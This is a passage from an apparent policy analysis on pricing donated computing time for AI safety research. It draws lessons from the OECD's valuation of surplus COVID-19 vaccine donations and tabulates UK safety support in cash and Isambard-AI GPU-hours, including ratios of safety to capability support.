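### Surplus vaccines as foreign aid

Foreign aid statistics show what can happen when governments put a price on something they already own. By 2021 rich countries had bought more COVID-19 vaccines than they needed and gave some of the surplus to poorer countries. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, the group of donor governments that sets the rules for official aid, had to decide whether to count these doses as aid and at what price.

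The committee generally values gifts in kind at their market price, or at the purchase price if there is none. The OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* (2022) explains that this was hard to apply because prices varied widely by vaccine and buyer. The committee's secretariat proposed a single price of $6.72 a dose. This was the average price of donated doses that reached poorer countries through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme. Donors that had paid less than this were supposed to report a lower amount.

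Hungary refused to agree to the standard price of $6.72 a dose, arguing that the value of a gift depends on the resources a country gives up, as Chadwick and Worley (2022) report in *Hungary thwarts consensus on vax donation rules*. Hungary also stood to gain because it had bought some expensive doses. It reported $36 million of aid, or about $10.60 a dose, instead of the $22.9 million that the standard price would have given. Without Hungary's consent, the standard price became guidance that donors were free to ignore.

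Aid charities opposed counting donated vaccine doses as aid at any price, because governments had bought them for their own citizens at a time of shortage. The UK, for example, planned to spend 0.5% of national income on aid, so counting surplus vaccines could mean less money for other aid. Chadwick and Worley report that researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, put the British cost at $4.40 a dose. If the UK had counted its 100 million pledged doses at $6.72 each, it would have claimed $232 million more than it had paid.

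Surplus vaccine doses made up $2.3 billion, or 1.3%, of official aid in 2021. Devex's *OECD warns donors against complacency as the worst is yet to come* reports nearly 357 million doses, an average of about $6.44 each. Donors recorded very different values per dose. Bond's *Counting excess vaccine donations as ODA inflated aid in 2021* (2023), published by a network of British aid charities, found that Czechia recorded $3.97 a dose and the UK about $4.50. Japan recorded $6.72 although it gave only AstraZeneca doses, which Czechia, Belgium and Hungary each recorded at about $2.10. The United States, the Netherlands, Australia and Luxembourg donated surplus doses but chose not to count them as aid.

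The OECD secretariat maintained that its guidance had prevented donors from inflating their aid, and that it had checked this with each donor. Bond's figures cast some doubt on that, unless Japan really paid three times as much as the European buyers. Five countries, including the UK, also did not record the types and numbers of doses in the OECD's aid database, which made their prices hard to check.

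The committee kept the system for 2022, at $6.66 a dose, over the objections of a few members, according to Eurodad's *OECD DAC*. For aid from 2023 onwards, however, the OECD's *COVID-19 related activities in official development assistance (ODA)* excludes surplus doses unless a developing country or an international health body has directly requested them. Doses that qualify count at $6.66, or at the donor's actual cost if that is lower. Expired doses don't count.

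Much of this applies to computing time. A government that reports its own spending shouldn't claim the list price of £2.61 ($3.53) for an hour that cost it £1.11. It should publish the number of hours so that readers can check the price. The rule about requests also applies, because safety teams apply for the hours they need, whereas nobody has requested most of the capacity in an announcement about a whole supercomputer. Credits that lapse unused are much like expired doses.

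The accusation that donors were only giving away leftovers applies less well to computing time. It might apply to idle GPUs, but when a machine is fully booked, the donated hours could have gone to another project.

Publishing quantities alongside costs can also reveal confidential prices. Some donors had confidential contracts, and readers could have worked out the price by dividing the reported aid by the number of doses. A government that buys cloud computing at a secret discount would face the same problem, but it could still publish the hours without the cost, which is another advantage of physical units.

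### What safety researchers lack

Computing time is worth its price only to a team with enough people to use it. If a government gives safety researchers GPU-hours when they mainly need staff, adding the value of those hours to its cash spending will overstate how much it has helped them.

The figures Allen and Taufer cite, about four GPUs per researcher and 85% without a cloud budget, come from a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. However, the survey had only 50 respondents, recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, and it covered AI academics in general, not safety researchers. Researchers without a cloud budget may also still have computers, because universities often prefer to own their machines. Eight A100s cost less than $200,000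 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

How much the shortage matters depends on the experiment. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, four A100 GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a small open language model, from scratch in 18 days, but would take 170 days to train a version about seven times as large. Four GPUs may therefore be enough for a safety team that analyses small existing models, but probably not for one that needs to train larger models from scratch.

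Surveys that cover both staff and computing tend to find that staff are the bigger constraint. When CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, more of them named talent than computing as a limit on which projects they pursued. Talent was also a higher priority than computing for any extra money.

There is some similar evidence from AI safety. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that safety organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. But the interviews were about hiring, so they were more likely to reveal a shortage of people than of GPUs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, also warns that many sources on the subject are outdated or unreliable.

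Other sources emphasize computing and model access more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), independent researchers often lack the computing, money and infrastructure to study model training as effectively as companies can, and they can't examine the more capable models that companies keep for internal use. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, recommends that governments encourage companies to waive access charges for poorly funded research groups.

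Researchers' needs also vary by method. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts in AI safety and ethics rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle to research with human participants, followed by funding and access to participants. More GPU-hours would do little to reduce these obstacles.

This evidence suggests that $274,000 of computing time is often worth less to a team than $274,000 in cash, which could pay for computing or staff. It doesn't establish which shortage is worst for safety researchers as a whole. This difference in value may be growing in the United States. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and that the share of successful applications fell from 26% to 19%. NAIRR kept growing, so some teams may now find it easier to get GPU-hours than to hire someone to use them.

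However, using a public machine can save some staff time. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* describes graduate students who have to repair machines and update software for their research groups. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, a proposal for a shared computing provider, describes similar work at safety groups outside industry. On a national machine, the computer centre's staff would do most of this work, although students would first have to learn an unfamiliar system.

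A scheme could measure the value of its computing hours by asking teams how much cash they would have accepted instead. It should ask after making its awards, when teams have less reason to exaggerate.

### A tally for the United Kingdom

The cash figure here is UK AISI's £66 million a year. It leaves out AI safety research grants from other UK public bodies, and some of it may pay for work that isn't research.

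The in-kind figure covers only Isambard-AI, which delivers about 40.6 million GPU-hours a year at 85% utilisation. The share of those hours that goes to safety research is unknown, so the figure relies on assumed shares. A GPU-hour has a full cost of £1.11 to £1.66 and a list price of £2.61.

| Assumed share for safety | GPU-hours a year | Value at full cost | Value at list price | Cash plus full cost | Cash plus list price |
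|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 million | £0.5m to £0.7m | £1.1m | £66.5m to £66.7m | £67.1m |
| 5% | 2.0 million | £2.3m to £3.4m | £5.3m | £68.3m to £69.4m | £71.3m |
| 20% | 8.1 million | £9.0m to £13.5m | £21.2m | £75.0m to £79.5m | £87.2m |

If safety projects get 1% of the hours, computing time adds less than 2% to the cash figure at either price, so the choice of price hardly matters. If they get 20%, it adds between 14% and 32%, depending on the price.

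The unknown share affects the estimate of in-kind support far more than the price does. Raising the share from 1% to 20% multiplies the estimate by 20, while using the list price instead of the lowest full cost multiplies it by about 2.4. The government would therefore improve the tally more by publishing the share than by settling on a price. Until it does, a separate entry such as "£66 million in cash, plus an unknown number of GPU-hours" is more accurate than any of the combined totals.

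The price used to value computing time would matter more if the government had a spending target. Suppose it promised £75 million a year for safety research and kept cash spending at £66 million. If computing time were valued at £1.11 an hour, the government would have to give safety projects 20% of Isambard-AI to make up the difference. At list price, 8.5% would be enough. The government could therefore meet its target with less than half the computing time by choosing the higher price.

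*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions two targets for safety. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI promised in 2023 to use 20% of the computing power it had secured to work on aligning superintelligent AI. The first target is measured in money, so if an organisation counted computing towards it, a high price for that computing could make the target easier to meet. A target stated as a share of computing doesn't have this weakness.

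### Comparing safety with capabilities

Comparing public support for safety with public support for AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful, is misleading unless both figures count in-kind support the same way.

Suppose the UK spends £100 million a year in cash on capability research, a figure invented for this example. The example takes its shares of computing time from Gan's model of a private AI company, which starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. On a public machine, the customer share could stand for work in fields such as medicine and materials. These shares aren't an estimate of how researchers use Isambard-AI.

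The table gives the amount of safety support for every £1 of capability support.

| What the comparison includes | Computing at £1.11 an hour | Computing at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only, on both sides | 66p | 66p |
| Cash and computing on both sides | 56p | 47p |
| Computing on the safety side only | 68p | 71p |
| Computing on the capability side only | 54p | 43p |

At list price, the figure can be anywhere from 43p to 71p, depending on which computing time is counted. A government that wanted to look committed to safety could add UK AISI's computing time to its safety spending and leave out the hours it gave to companies such as Prima Mente and Cosine. A critic could count the companies' hours and leave out UK AISI's.

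Counting computing on both sides lowers the ratio in this example because the machine's hours favour capabilities more than the cash does. In general, where S and C are cash support for safety and capabilities, and s and c are the value of in-kind support:

(S + s) / (C + c) < S / C whenever s / c < S / C

Here safety projects receive 66p of cash for every £1 that goes to capabilities (S/C = 0.66), but only one computing hour for every ten (s/c = 0.1). Adding computing to both sides therefore lowers the ratio of safety to capability support. To prevent that, safety projects would need 33% of the machine's hours, compared with 50% for capabilities. Reporting cash and computing separately shows the difference between the two ratios without putting a price on computing time.

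The ratio also depends on which projects lose hours when safety research gets more. Gan asks this about a private company, where extra computing for safety must come from either customers or capability research. Suppose safety's share of the public machine rises from 5% to 20%. With computing valued at list price and counted on both sides, the ratio rises from 47p to 57p if the extra hours come from medicine and materials. It rises to 64p if they come from capability projects, even though safety researchers receive the same number of hours in both cases.
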